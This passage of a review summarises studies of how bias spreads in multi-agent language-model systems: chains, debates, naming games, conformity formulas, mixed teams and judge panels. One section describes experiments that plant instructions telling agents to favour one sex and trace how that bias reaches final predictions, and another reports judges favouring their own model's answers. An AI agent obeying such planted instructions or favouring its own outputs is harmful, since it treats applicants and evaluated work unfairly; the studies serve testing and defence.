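GPT-4o-mini's answers became about twice as uneven, with most of the increase in the first network. Mixing two models gave a result between those of the two models on their own, so mixing did not remove the effect. In the single fully connected network, DeepSeek-R1's first agent scored 0.26, about three times GPT-4o-mini's 0.09, which left it less room to rise. Its low ratio therefore does not mean that its answers were more even.

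### Whether a firmer answer is a more biased one

The Gini coefficient measures how strongly an agent prefers one candidate, whatever the reason. Treating any departure from equal probabilities as bias makes sense only if the candidates are equally deserving. In one scenario, three patients aged 50, 80 and 90 need the same kidney. The first agent gave the youngest patient a probability of 80% and the last agent gave him 90%, on the grounds that younger patients usually live longer after a transplant. Many people object to rationing organs by age, but others consider it fair, and using the Gini coefficient to measure bias automatically classifies their view as biased.

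The prompts in the paper's appendix also tell agents to consider age, race and gender when choosing, so the scores don't measure how often agents would discriminate without being asked. Some prompts are unclear as well. In the website scenario, agents decide whether to suspend each user, and an agent told to "prioritise" a user could take that as a reason to punish or to protect them.

The candidates were not always matched either. In one job scenario, only one of the three had launched a diversity programme at a previous employer. The agents cited this when they raised that candidate's probability from 50% to 60%.

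Li and colleagues also found that, across the 70 scenarios, the last agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. This is better evidence of group bias than the Gini coefficient, but it doesn't show that passing answers along strengthened the preference, because the researchers didn't compare the last agent's choices with the first agent's.

In these experiments, most of the models became more confident after reading one another's reasons. Whether unfair treatment grows too depends on what the first answer was based on. The experiments used mostly older models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that all 13 models tested followed earlier agents' choices, but more capable models generally did so less.

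### A sentence about young innovators

Agents often receive background text from a search or a company's files, and this text can introduce a bias that later agents reinforce. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a chain of Gemini agents three visa applicants with the same qualifications. In one version, the prompt included the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society."

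| | Applicant aged 40 | Applicant aged 60 | Applicant aged 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| With the sentence, agent 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| With the sentence, agents 2 to 4 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Adding the sentence widened the gap between the youngest and oldest applicants from 10 points to 60 by the end of the chain. Of those 50 extra points, 40 appeared in the first agent's answer, before any agent had read another's reasons. The second agent added 10 and the last two added none. The example is therefore stronger evidence that background text can sway a single agent than that a chain amplifies the effect.

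Li and colleagues call the sentence neutral, and it does not mention visas or any applicant. But it praises youth in a task where age was one of the few differences between the applicants, and the prompt told the agents to take it into account. The first agent wrote that real visa decisions must not discriminate by age and that it was following its instructions. This single scenario also can't show how often such a sentence would tip a decision. A developer can check for the problem by running only the first agent, with and without the background text.

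### Agents that represent social groups

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, used tests where preferring any group is clearly a mistake. They took questions from three collections of stereotypes, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and gave each one three possible answers. Two answers expressed a stereotype, and the third, correct answer was that the text gave too little information to tell. For example, a question might be which of two colleagues at a bar, one of them Irish, got drunk.

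Four agents answered separately, then read one another's answers and reasons and revised their own over up to four rounds. In some runs, each agent had to represent a social group. These were either the groups the question was about ("conflicting") or other groups ("non-conflicting"). The agents had instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini avoided stereotypes on BBQ.

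| | Conflicting groups | Non-conflicting groups | No assigned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

When agents had no assigned groups, cooperation did not make GPT-4.1-mini more prone to stereotypes, but weaker models did worse when they cooperated. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, avoided stereotypes on 66.0% of questions when working alone and 59.6% when four copies cooperated.

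The comparison is harder on teams than on single agents because a team passes only if all four agents avoid the stereotypes in their final answers. If each agent did so 86.4% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed on only 0.864<sup>4</sup> = 56% of questions. The cooperating team scored 84.3%, so its members must have made mistakes on the same questions or corrected one another. The competing team's 26.7% is too low to be explained by the stricter test alone.

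The instructions probably account for much of that fall. Competing agents were told that their main aim was to argue for their group's answer and to present it as the better one unless there was compelling evidence against it. An agent that represents one of the two groups in a question can hardly follow these instructions by answering that nobody knows. The result is a reason to avoid designing agents as advocates for social groups, but it is weak evidence about agents that only share their work.

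Assigned identities can also affect agents in less adversarial settings. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), agents given male or white personas seemed less trustworthy to other agents and insisted less on their own views. Agents with various personas also favoured members of their own group. A developer who adds personas for variety may therefore change which agents' arguments influence the others.

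### Measuring how a stereotype spreads

The share of stereotype-free conversations shows the outcome but not how it came about. Nguyen and colleagues therefore defined three rates for each round:

- The emergence rate is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time.
- The propagation rate is the share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given, out of those that could switch.
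- The amplification rate is the number of agents giving stereotyped answers divided by the number that did so before the discussion.

Suppose one of four agents starts with a stereotyped answer and the other three say that nobody knows. If one of those three adopts the stereotype in the first round, the propagation rate is 1/3 and the amplification rate is 2/1 = 2. If another adopts it in the second round, the rates are 1/2 and 3.

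In the worst cases across models and settings, the emergence rate exceeded 70%, the propagation rate exceeded 80% and the amplification rate exceeded 3. Emergence and propagation peaked in the first round of discussion and then fell quickly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that stereotypes spread fastest when the agents already share them. For example, agents representing Asian and Western groups both linked Africans with poverty, but the two groups linked organised crime with different nationalities.

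A high amplification rate does not always mean a bad outcome, because the rate depends on how many agents were biased at the start. If one agent in a hundred starts with a stereotype and three end with one, the rate is 3. If 75 start with a stereotype and 75 end with one, the rate is only 1. This helps explain why competition produced less amplification than cooperation in the teams of GPT agents, even though competition left far fewer conversations free of stereotypes. Developers therefore need to report the final share of biased answers alongside the rate.

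### The number of links and the order of agents

Nguyen and colleagues also varied how many teammates each agent could see when teams of five agents representing conflicting groups cooperated on BBQ. The table gives the share of conversations free of stereotypes. A network's density is the share of possible links that it uses.

| Network | Density | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
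| Fully connected | 100% | 81.8% | 70.7% |
| Layered | 60% | 84.4% | 80.8% |
| Star | 40% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Chain | 40% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

Moving from a fully connected network to a chain raised the share by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 13 points for Llama. One likely reason is that an agent with fewer links sees fewer stereotyped answers to copy. But Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found in *Corrupting Ties* that deliberately inserting a biased answer changes decisions most in chains and less in fully connected networks. The next agent in a chain may see only the biased answer, while an agent in a dense network also sees answers that contradict it.

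The order of the agents in a chain matters too. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. They ran all 24 possible orders and changed nothing else. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first.

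Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety and fairness depend on how agents interact and not on model size, but the range in overall approval rates shrank from 59 points to 22 with the larger model. Because these figures don't measure gaps between groups, they show that the order can determine whether an applicant gets a loan, but not which groups lose most from a bad order.

One way to avoid the problem is to have the agents answer separately, so that there is no order to choose, and let another agent, the judge, combine their answers. But the judge has to be good enough for the task. With the small Llama model, this arrangement approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. Approving nearly everyone keeps gaps between groups small, but it makes the assessment useless to the lender. The larger model approved about 75% of applicants with low credit scores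 and 90% of those with high ones. A developer who needs a chain can instead run a sample of cases in several orders and have a person review those where the decision changes.

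## How a group of agents settles on a biased consensus

Agents that answer repeatedly and see one another's answers can settle on a shared choice without a leader or a fixed order. If each agent tends to repeat what others have just answered, an answer with a small early lead can spread until almost all of them give it. Researchers have studied this in a game where every answer is equally good, so a consistent favourite must come from the agents.

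### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, such as the letter Q or M, without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a two-player game without mentioning a wider group, and agents earn no extra points if the whole group agrees.

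All four models reached group-wide agreement, as did groups of up to 200 agents in further tests. The table shows the results when the only names were Q and M.

| Model | Chose M on the first move | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-move figures differs significantly from 50%, yet the Llama groups overwhelmingly settled on M. The result for Claude is weaker, because coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Another experiment suggests that Claude had no clear favourite. Five agents that always gave the other letter could overturn a settled group of 24 Claude agents, whichever letter it had settled on. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent could overturn agreement on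 Q, but it took six to overturn agreement on M.

The letters have no social meaning, so a group's preference for M harms nobody. The experiment matters because testing single agents on their first move did not predict that preference.

The preference appeared once agents had a history to respond to. After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it hadn't. After two mismatches, its choice depended on the letters. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M, chose M next 85% of the time. With all the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share choosing M rose to 56% by the third move. Agents then met partners playing M more often, so they matched on M and repeated it more often.

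The agents were therefore neutral only on their first move. The model already had a preference that depended on history, and the game revealed and amplified it. A developer could test for such a preference with a single agent by giving it pairs of histories that are identical except that the letters are swapped. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found a preference emerging in a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, so instruction training is unlikely to be the sole cause.

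Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the game's rules make agreement trivial and that models may know from their training data how such games end. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they tested assumed there were only two players. In a larger group, agents that always stuck to their first match would prevent general agreement, because different pairs match on different names. The objection is a good reason to be cautious about treating these groups as models of human society, but it doesn't explain why the groups chose M over Q.

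### Words that describe people

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. Individually, the models had nearly the same tendencies on "her" and "his". Yet groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

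Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Larger groups made the outcome more certain. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as group size increased.

These words were still only labels in a matching game. An agent that says "his" to match its partner has not made a decision about a man or a woman, so the results show how a preference spreads but not whether it would lead to unfair treatment.

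### A formula for consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a formula from the physics of magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Suppose agents choose between options A and B in rounds, and each sees the others' previous answers. The group's lean, *m*, is the share that chose A minus the share that chose B, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone chose A. In simplified form, an agent's inclination towards A is *c* × *m* + *h*, where *c* is the pull of conformity and *h* is the agent's own bias. The sampling temperature *T* determines how closely its choice follows that inclination:

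P(A) = e<sup>*x*</sup> / (e<sup>*x*</sup> + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *x* = (*c* × *m* + *h*)/*T*

The group's next lean is P(A) − P(B), a quantity mathematicians call the hyperbolic tangent of *x*:

*m*(next) = tanh[(*c* × *m* + *h*)/*T*]

The table shows the share choosing A when *c* = 1, *h* = 0.05 and 55% chose A in the first round.

| Round | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
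| 2 | 65% | 54% |
| 3 | 80% | 53% |
| 4 | 93% | 53% |
| 5 | 97% | 53% |
| 6 | 98% | 53% |

At *T* = 0.5, agents working alone would also choose A 55% of the time, so seeing one another's answers turns a slight bias into near-unanimity. At *T* = 2, the split moves towards 52 to 48.

The difference depends on *c*/*T*. For small *x*, tanh *x* is close to *x*, so if the agents have no bias of their own, each round multiplies the lean by about *c*/*T*. The lean fades if this ratio is below 1 and grows if above 1. In the example, the ratio is 2 at the lower temperature and 0.5 at the higher one. When the ratio is below 1, a group still enlarges its members' bias, but only to about *h*/(*T* − *c*), compared with *h*/*T* for agents working alone. At *T* = 2, working as a group doubles the lean from 0.025 to 0.05.

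The threshold is sharp only in very large groups, because chance matters more in small ones. At *T* = 0.5, the example group moves towards B if fewer than about 45% of the first answers are A. If 1,000 agents each choose A with a probability of 55%, this almost never happens. With ten such agents, four or fewer choose A 26% of the time, so a small group will sometimes settle on the option its members slightly disfavour. This is consistent with Flint and colleagues' finding that outcomes are more certain in larger groups.

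Small groups can also look one-sided by chance when conformity is weak. If 11 agents each chose by flipping a fair coin, the average lean in either direction would be 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38. In a small group, measured consensus therefore declines gradually as the temperature rises instead of vanishing at the threshold.

### Tests on 11 models

Okawa tested 11 models from five families on two tasks with no correct answer. In one, agents chose between the symbols O and I, and Okawa added a bias of known size by raising the probability of one symbol. In the other, agents read about two jobs, such as coordinating a security detail and arranging food, and decided whether Jane or John should do the first. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led groups to agree almost unanimously, often within a few rounds. Groups stayed more divided at higher temperatures. With *c* and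 *h* fitted to the data, the formula closely matched the results.

The main measure of consensus ignores its direction, so a group that unanimously put Jane in charge of security and one that unanimously chose John would count as equally biased. Near-unanimity at a low temperature is also weak evidence of conformity, because copies of one model will agree at temperature 0 even if they never see one another's answers.

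The fitted values of *c* for the GPT models were negative, which means the agents tended to move away from the majority. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents became nearly unanimous at low temperatures. If the fit is right, a shared bias must have produced that agreement.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar pattern in three small models. Each agent on a square grid saw whether its four neighbours were in state "yes" or "no" and chose its own state. At the lowest temperature, De Nobili's fit for Llama 3.1 8B estimates the strength of an agent's own preference at about 2.8 and each neighbour's influence at 0.35. By this fit, an agent whose four neighbours were all in the state it disliked would still choose its preferred state 94% of the time. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference". The preference is only twice as strong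 as the combined influence of four neighbours, so an agent that sees many others could behave differently.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger conformity. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to nine models choosing between 100 pairs of opinions, in groups of 50 where each agent saw everyone else's choice. GPT-5 mini followed the majority, so the negative values for older GPT models may not apply to newer ones or to other tasks. But the agents had little to go on besides each other's choices, because they saw no arguments and did not know their own previous opinion.

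Strong conformity can keep a group on an opinion it would not otherwise choose. Agents running Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. But when 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed with it. De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group did not switch back. For "renewable energy", by contrast, even 225 agents that always supported the opposing opinion had no lasting effect.

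In the formula, the difference comes from the strength of the agents' own bias. With *c* = 1 and *T* = 0.5, a large group can stay stuck on the option it disfavours if *h* is below about 0.27, while a stronger bias returns it to the option it favours. By this kind of calculation, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group misaligned, meaning that its choice differs from the one it would make after an even start. On a contested political question, that difference does not show which opinion is right.

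### Investing and judging

Okawa also ran two more realistic tasks, each with seven rounds of discussion. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents planned how to invest $10,000, and Okawa measured bias by the share they put into American assets. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers written by those two models, and Okawa measured how far the judges favoured their own model's answers. At a temperature of 0.1, biases in the first answers became the consensus within one or two rounds. Groups at higher temperatures were less affected by their first answers.

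Raising the temperature, the remedy these results suggest, didn't always work in other experiments. If *c* and *h* stay fixed, the formula implies that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the effect of conformity to a fifth. When De Marzo and colleagues made that change with two models, the agents' tendency to follow the majority barely changed, possibly because the researchers shuffled the list of opinions and changed the agents' names each time, so much of the randomness may have come from the prompt. In De Nobili's experiment, Mistral 7B agents still reached near-complete agreement at a temperature of 3.2. A developer therefore can't calculate a safe temperature from the formula and has to test the actual group.

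### Mixing models or temperatures

Mixing models can weaken a biased consensus because the models' biases may point in different directions and some models conform less than others. Okawa tested groups of three agents on a range of added biases. When all three ran the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3), the final lean ranged from −0.7 to 0.5. In mixed groups it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2, so the most one-sided average split fell from 85–15 to 75–25. Okawa had predicted the mixed groups' results using only values fitted to the single-model groups, which makes this one of the better tests of the formula.

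The benefit of mixing models depends on which ones a developer combines. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across their 100 opinion pairs, and mixing can't cancel a bias that all the models share. Even opposite biases may not prevent lock-in. If half the agents have *h* = 0.05 and half have *h* = −0.05, the group has no overall bias, but with *c*/*T* = 2 a large majority will still settle on one option by chance. The bias would average out over many decisions, but an applicant judged only once could still face a group that happened to be almost unanimously against them.

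Mixing temperatures works by adding agents that respond less strongly to the majority. If half the agents in the earlier example have *T* = 0.5 and half have *T* = 2, the group ends at about 79 to 21 instead of 98 to 2. But most of that improvement comes from the higher average temperature. For small leans, a group's response depends on the average of 1/*T*, which is higher in a mixed group than in a uniform group with the same average temperature. If half the agents have *T* = 0.5 and half have *T* = 2.5, the average of 1/*T* is 1.2, which is above the threshold when *c* = 1, while a uniform group at *T* = 1.5 stays below it at 0.67.

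In the realistic tasks, Okawa compared uniform groups at 1.5 with groups whose temperatures were spread narrowly around 1.5.

| | All at 1.5 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investing: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investing: return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging: agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

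All four results moved in the hoped-for direction, but if the ranges are standard errors, as they are in Okawa's charts, every difference could be due to chance. The formula also predicts almost no effect from such a narrow spread. The evidence is therefore better for mixing models than for mixing temperatures.

### What a higher temperature costs

More randomness could make agents less accurate, but Okawa found no loss of accuracy over the range where bias fell. In both realistic tasks, groups at low temperatures were more biased and performed worse. However, neither task is a demanding test of accuracy. The investment returns covered only about five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026, and luck could easily have decided which portfolios did best over that period. In the judging task, a judge that stops favouring its own model's weaker answers will automatically agree with people more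 often. Neither task required a long calculation that one random error would spoil.

Under the formula, a higher temperature weakens sound tendencies along with biased ones, as a stronger penalty does in reward training. If option A is the correct answer and *h* reflects the agents' knowledge, the group in the example ends up 98% correct at *T* = 0.5 but only about 52% correct at *T* = 2.

Okawa's model also leaves out much of what agents do in practice. It reduces their answers to a few fixed options, two in the main tests, and assumes they respond only to the latest round. In the two tasks used to fit the formula, agents saw one another's choices but not the reasons for them. A real group that exchanges arguments could abandon a biased first answer after hearing a good argument, or become more committed to it if a bad argument is persuasive.

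A developer can check how discussion changes bias and accuracy by running the group at several temperatures on questions with known answers and measuring both in the first and last rounds. If the first-round answers are just as accurate as the last and less biased, the developer can combine them and skip the discussion.

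## Whether teams of agents are more biased than their members

A team of agents can reach a biased answer without being more biased than its members, since each of them might have given the same answer alone. To show that teamwork adds bias, researchers have to compare the team with its members on the same cases. They also have to choose a benchmark, because a team can have a wider gap between groups than its fairest member but a narrower one than its average member. The evidence that teamwork adds bias is clearest when the team is more biased than every member.

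### Predicting income and credit risk

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) compared the bias of 20 teams, each made up of three different models, with that of their members. Twelve teams predicted whether people in a standard income dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted which customers of a German bank were a high credit risk. The agents read one another's answers from the start in one arrangement, and wrote their own drafts first in the other. The agents continued their discussion until all three agreed, for at most five rounds.

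The researchers compared each team's gaps between men and women with those of each member working alone. In the median comparison, the team's accuracy gap was 3% smaller than the member's on the income data and 8% smaller on the credit data. But at the 99th percentile, the team's accuracy gap was about 2.3 times the member's on both datasets, and its gap in positive predictive value on the income data was about ten times the member's.

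One income team had a wider accuracy gap between men and women than any of its members did. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 10.9 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 10.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| Mistral Nemo alone | 11.5 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Team, reading answers from the start | 13.3 | 0.3 | 10.1 |
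| Team, writing drafts first | 13.6 | 14.7 | 5.6 |

In the first arrangement, the same team almost closed the gap in true positive rates, so by that measure it was fairer than every member. Another team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, had a smaller accuracy gap than any of its members. The members' gaps were 9.5 to 10.9 points alone, and the team's were 9.2 and 7.7 points in the two arrangements.

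Differences this small could be due to chance. The income test covered 488 people, and about a third of the people in the full dataset are women. Changing the predictions for three women would therefore move the accuracy gap by about 1.8 points, the whole difference between 11.5 and 13.3. With 20 teams, two arrangements and six measures, some teams would probably fall outside their members' range by chance.

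Agents in a team also had to give a reason for each answer, while the prompts told agents working alone to give no reasoning. Some of the differences may therefore come from writing out reasons rather than from discussion.

### How averages and worst cases mislead

The percentages in this study depend heavily on which member the team is compared with. One team consisted of GPT-4o mini (accuracy gap of 5.2 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.8 points) and GPT-4.1 nano (14.2 points). In the first arrangement, the team's gap was 12.1 points. The study counts this as three results: a rise of 133% over GPT-4o mini, a rise of 12% over Gemini 2.5 Pro and a fall of 15% from GPT-4.1 nano. The 133% rise is among the worst results in the study, although the team's gap was smaller than GPT-4.1 nano's.

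The tenfold increase has the same explanation. Grok 4 had a gap in predictive value of only 2.3 points when working alone, and a team that included it had a gap of 25.6. But another member, Claude Sonnet 4, had a gap of 27.7 points when working alone. The team was less fair than its fairest member, which matters to a lender that could have used Grok 4 by itself, but its gap was still smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's.

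The median misleads in the opposite direction, because the median change can be a small fall in bias even when nearly half of the comparisons get worse. A lender uses one particular team, and the median doesn't show whether that team got worse. Madigan and colleagues conclude that developers must test each team as a whole. Their results support that advice more strongly than the idea that discussion usually creates new bias.

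### Debate that reduced stereotyping

Some teams are less biased than a single agent. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used BBQ, the same set of questions about stereotypes that Nguyen and colleagues used. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using it. The unclear version gives no way to tell, while the clear version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app.

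For unclear questions, the bias score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. For clear questions, it is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer contradicts it. A model can score zero and still make many mistakes if they go equally in both directions, so accuracy matters too. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the bias score averaged over the two kinds of question.

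| | Bias score | Accuracy, unclear questions | Accuracy, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.031 | 91.9% | 86.8% |
| Majority of separate answers | 0.030 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Debate between three agents | 0.009 | 98.8% | 81.9% |
| Contrasting personas | 0.005 | 98.6% | 87.1% |

Debate between agents cut the bias score by 70%. A majority vote among separate answers hardly changed it, so the benefit came from the debate itself and not just from asking the model several times. Debate also lowered accuracy on clear questions by about 5 points, perhaps because agents became too ready to say that the answer couldn't be determined.

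In the last method, one model answers as a member of each of the two groups in the question and as a neutral member of the public. It revises these answers over three rounds, then drops the personas and gives a final answer. This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that agents representing social groups were more prone to stereotypes, but those agents kept their assigned groups to the end and some were told to compete, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their exchange to correct bias.

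Debate left the average bias score of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B about the same. The score fell from 0.078 to 0.034 on unclear questions but rose from 0.071 to 0.118 on clear ones. A developer who tested only unclear questions would have missed the increase.

The two studies' results also differ for this smaller model. Chen and colleagues found that debate raised its accuracy on unclear questions from about 60% to 83%. Nguyen and colleagues found that debate between agents with no assigned group lowered the share of correct answers from 66.0% to 64.1%. Much of the difference may come from the rule in Nguyen and colleagues' test that all four agents had to avoid the stereotype, and the rest from the studies' different prompts.

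### Agents instructed to favour one sex

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents predict which students would fail a mathematics or Portuguese course. They instructed chosen agents to favour one sex, then compared the predictions with those of the same system without the instruction to see how much of the bias reached the final decision.

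Their measure adds the fall in the favoured sex's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other sex's. Suppose a system predicts that 30% of women and 35% of men will fail, and the instruction changes these figures to 20% and 40%. The effect is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Any gap before the instruction cancels out, so the measure captures only the planted bias.

The full system had three agents and a conventional statistical model trained on other students' records. One agent summarised patterns in the data and a second predicted each student's result. If the second agent and the conventional model agreed, the system used the model's prediction; otherwise a third agent, the judge, decided.

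Wu and colleagues report that planted biases reinforced one another, so that instructing all the agents together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of instructing them separately. In the full system, with mathematics students and instructions to favour women, this held for only two of the five models.

| | Separate effects added together | All three agents instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
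| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Only Gemini 3's increase is clearly larger than the margin of error. The test covered about 79 people, a fifth of the 395 mathematics students, so changing one prediction in one run would move the measure by roughly 0.025. In the Portuguese course, Gemini 3's joint effect was 0.140 and its separate effects added up to 0.113, a difference small enough to be chance.

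The system's design can explain why effects sometimes multiply. Suppose the judge normally receives 5% of cases and favours women in a tenth of them, or 0.5% of all cases. Instructing only the predicting agent creates more disagreements and sends the judge 40% of cases, but the uninstructed judge still favours women in a tenth of those, or 4% of all cases. If only the judge is instructed, it favours women in 90% of the cases it receives, but it still receives only 5% of cases, so the total is 4.5%. Instructing both raises the total to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

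The conventional model was a good defence when only one agent was biased. With only the predicting agent instructed to favour women, the average effect across the five models was 74% smaller than in a system with neither the conventional model nor the judge. Instructions couldn't bias the conventional model because it doesn't process them. When the researchers gave every agent, including the judge, the biased instruction, the average effect was only about 30% smaller. A conventional model can also be biased itself, for example if its training labels are unfair.

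The effect also depended on which sex the instruction favoured. When a single agent made the predictions, instructions to favour women had the larger average effect in mathematics (0.246 against 0.095), while instructions to favour men had the larger effect in Portuguese. Tests of a system's resistance to planted bias therefore need to cover instructions favouring each sex. These experiments show how a system passes on planted bias, but they provide little evidence on whether teams develop bias without such instructions.

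### Panels of model judges

Teams of models also judge which of two answers is better. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant changes altered a panel's verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, added a statement that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason through the problem first. They then measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

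In one design, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it and the judge could revise it. Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of judge and critic. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a change of order fell from 82.1% to 71.5%, and two more rounds raised it only to 71.7%.

Some of this fall may be noise rather than bias, because the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree. Suppose a judge is unaffected by order, but criticism makes it reverse its verdict at random in 10% of cases. With two possible verdicts, its verdicts in the two orders would match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Counting how often the answer shown first wins would distinguish a preference for that position from random reversals.

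Teams with a separate final judge were more resistant to bias. Several models wrote judgements independently, and another model chose the best one or wrote its own verdict after reading them. Overall consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's. Larger panels improved consistency when the order changed, in one case from 79.3% to 85.4%, while panels of two tended to do worse than a single judge.

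Debate also worked better with a less biased critic. GPT-4o mini's consistency across the two orders was 79.3% when it judged alone and 66.7% after one round with a copy of itself. With a critic the researchers had modified to ignore order, it was 81.7%, rising to 83.1% after three rounds. These figures concern biases in judging answers, not gaps between social groups, and position bias has almost disappeared from some newer judges. The results still suggest that developers should check what each agent adds before assuming that criticism will correct errors.

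### Hiding who said what

One proposed safeguard is to remove the labels that tell agents which answer is their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared how often an agent that disagreed with a peer switched to the peer's answer with how often it kept its own. Both agents were copies of the same model, so on average neither answer deserved more trust.

Their theory calculates the support for each answer by adding the agent's earlier belief in it to a weight that depends on who gave it. The probability of choosing an answer is its support divided by the total support for all answers. Suppose an agent's belief in each of two answers is 3, but it gives a peer's answer a weight of 5 and its own a weight of 1. It then switches with a probability of (3 + 5)/12 = 67% and keeps its answer with a probability of (3 + 1)/12 = 33%. If it can't tell which answer is its own,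 the weights are equal and it chooses each answer with a probability of 50%.

The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 points. Without labels, the gap was 2.4 points. Removing the labels reduced the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer by only 14.9%.

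Hiding labels did not always lead agents to treat their own and their peers' answers equally. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from favouring the peer's answer by 15.1 points to favouring its own by 15.7. Hiding labels also can't stop agents from following an answer because several others gave it. And if one agent is an expert, the others may need to know which one. Choi and colleagues tested the method on reasoning questions, not social bias, so its effect on gaps between groups is unknown. It would do little about a stereotype that every agent shares.

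### Choosing who speaks first

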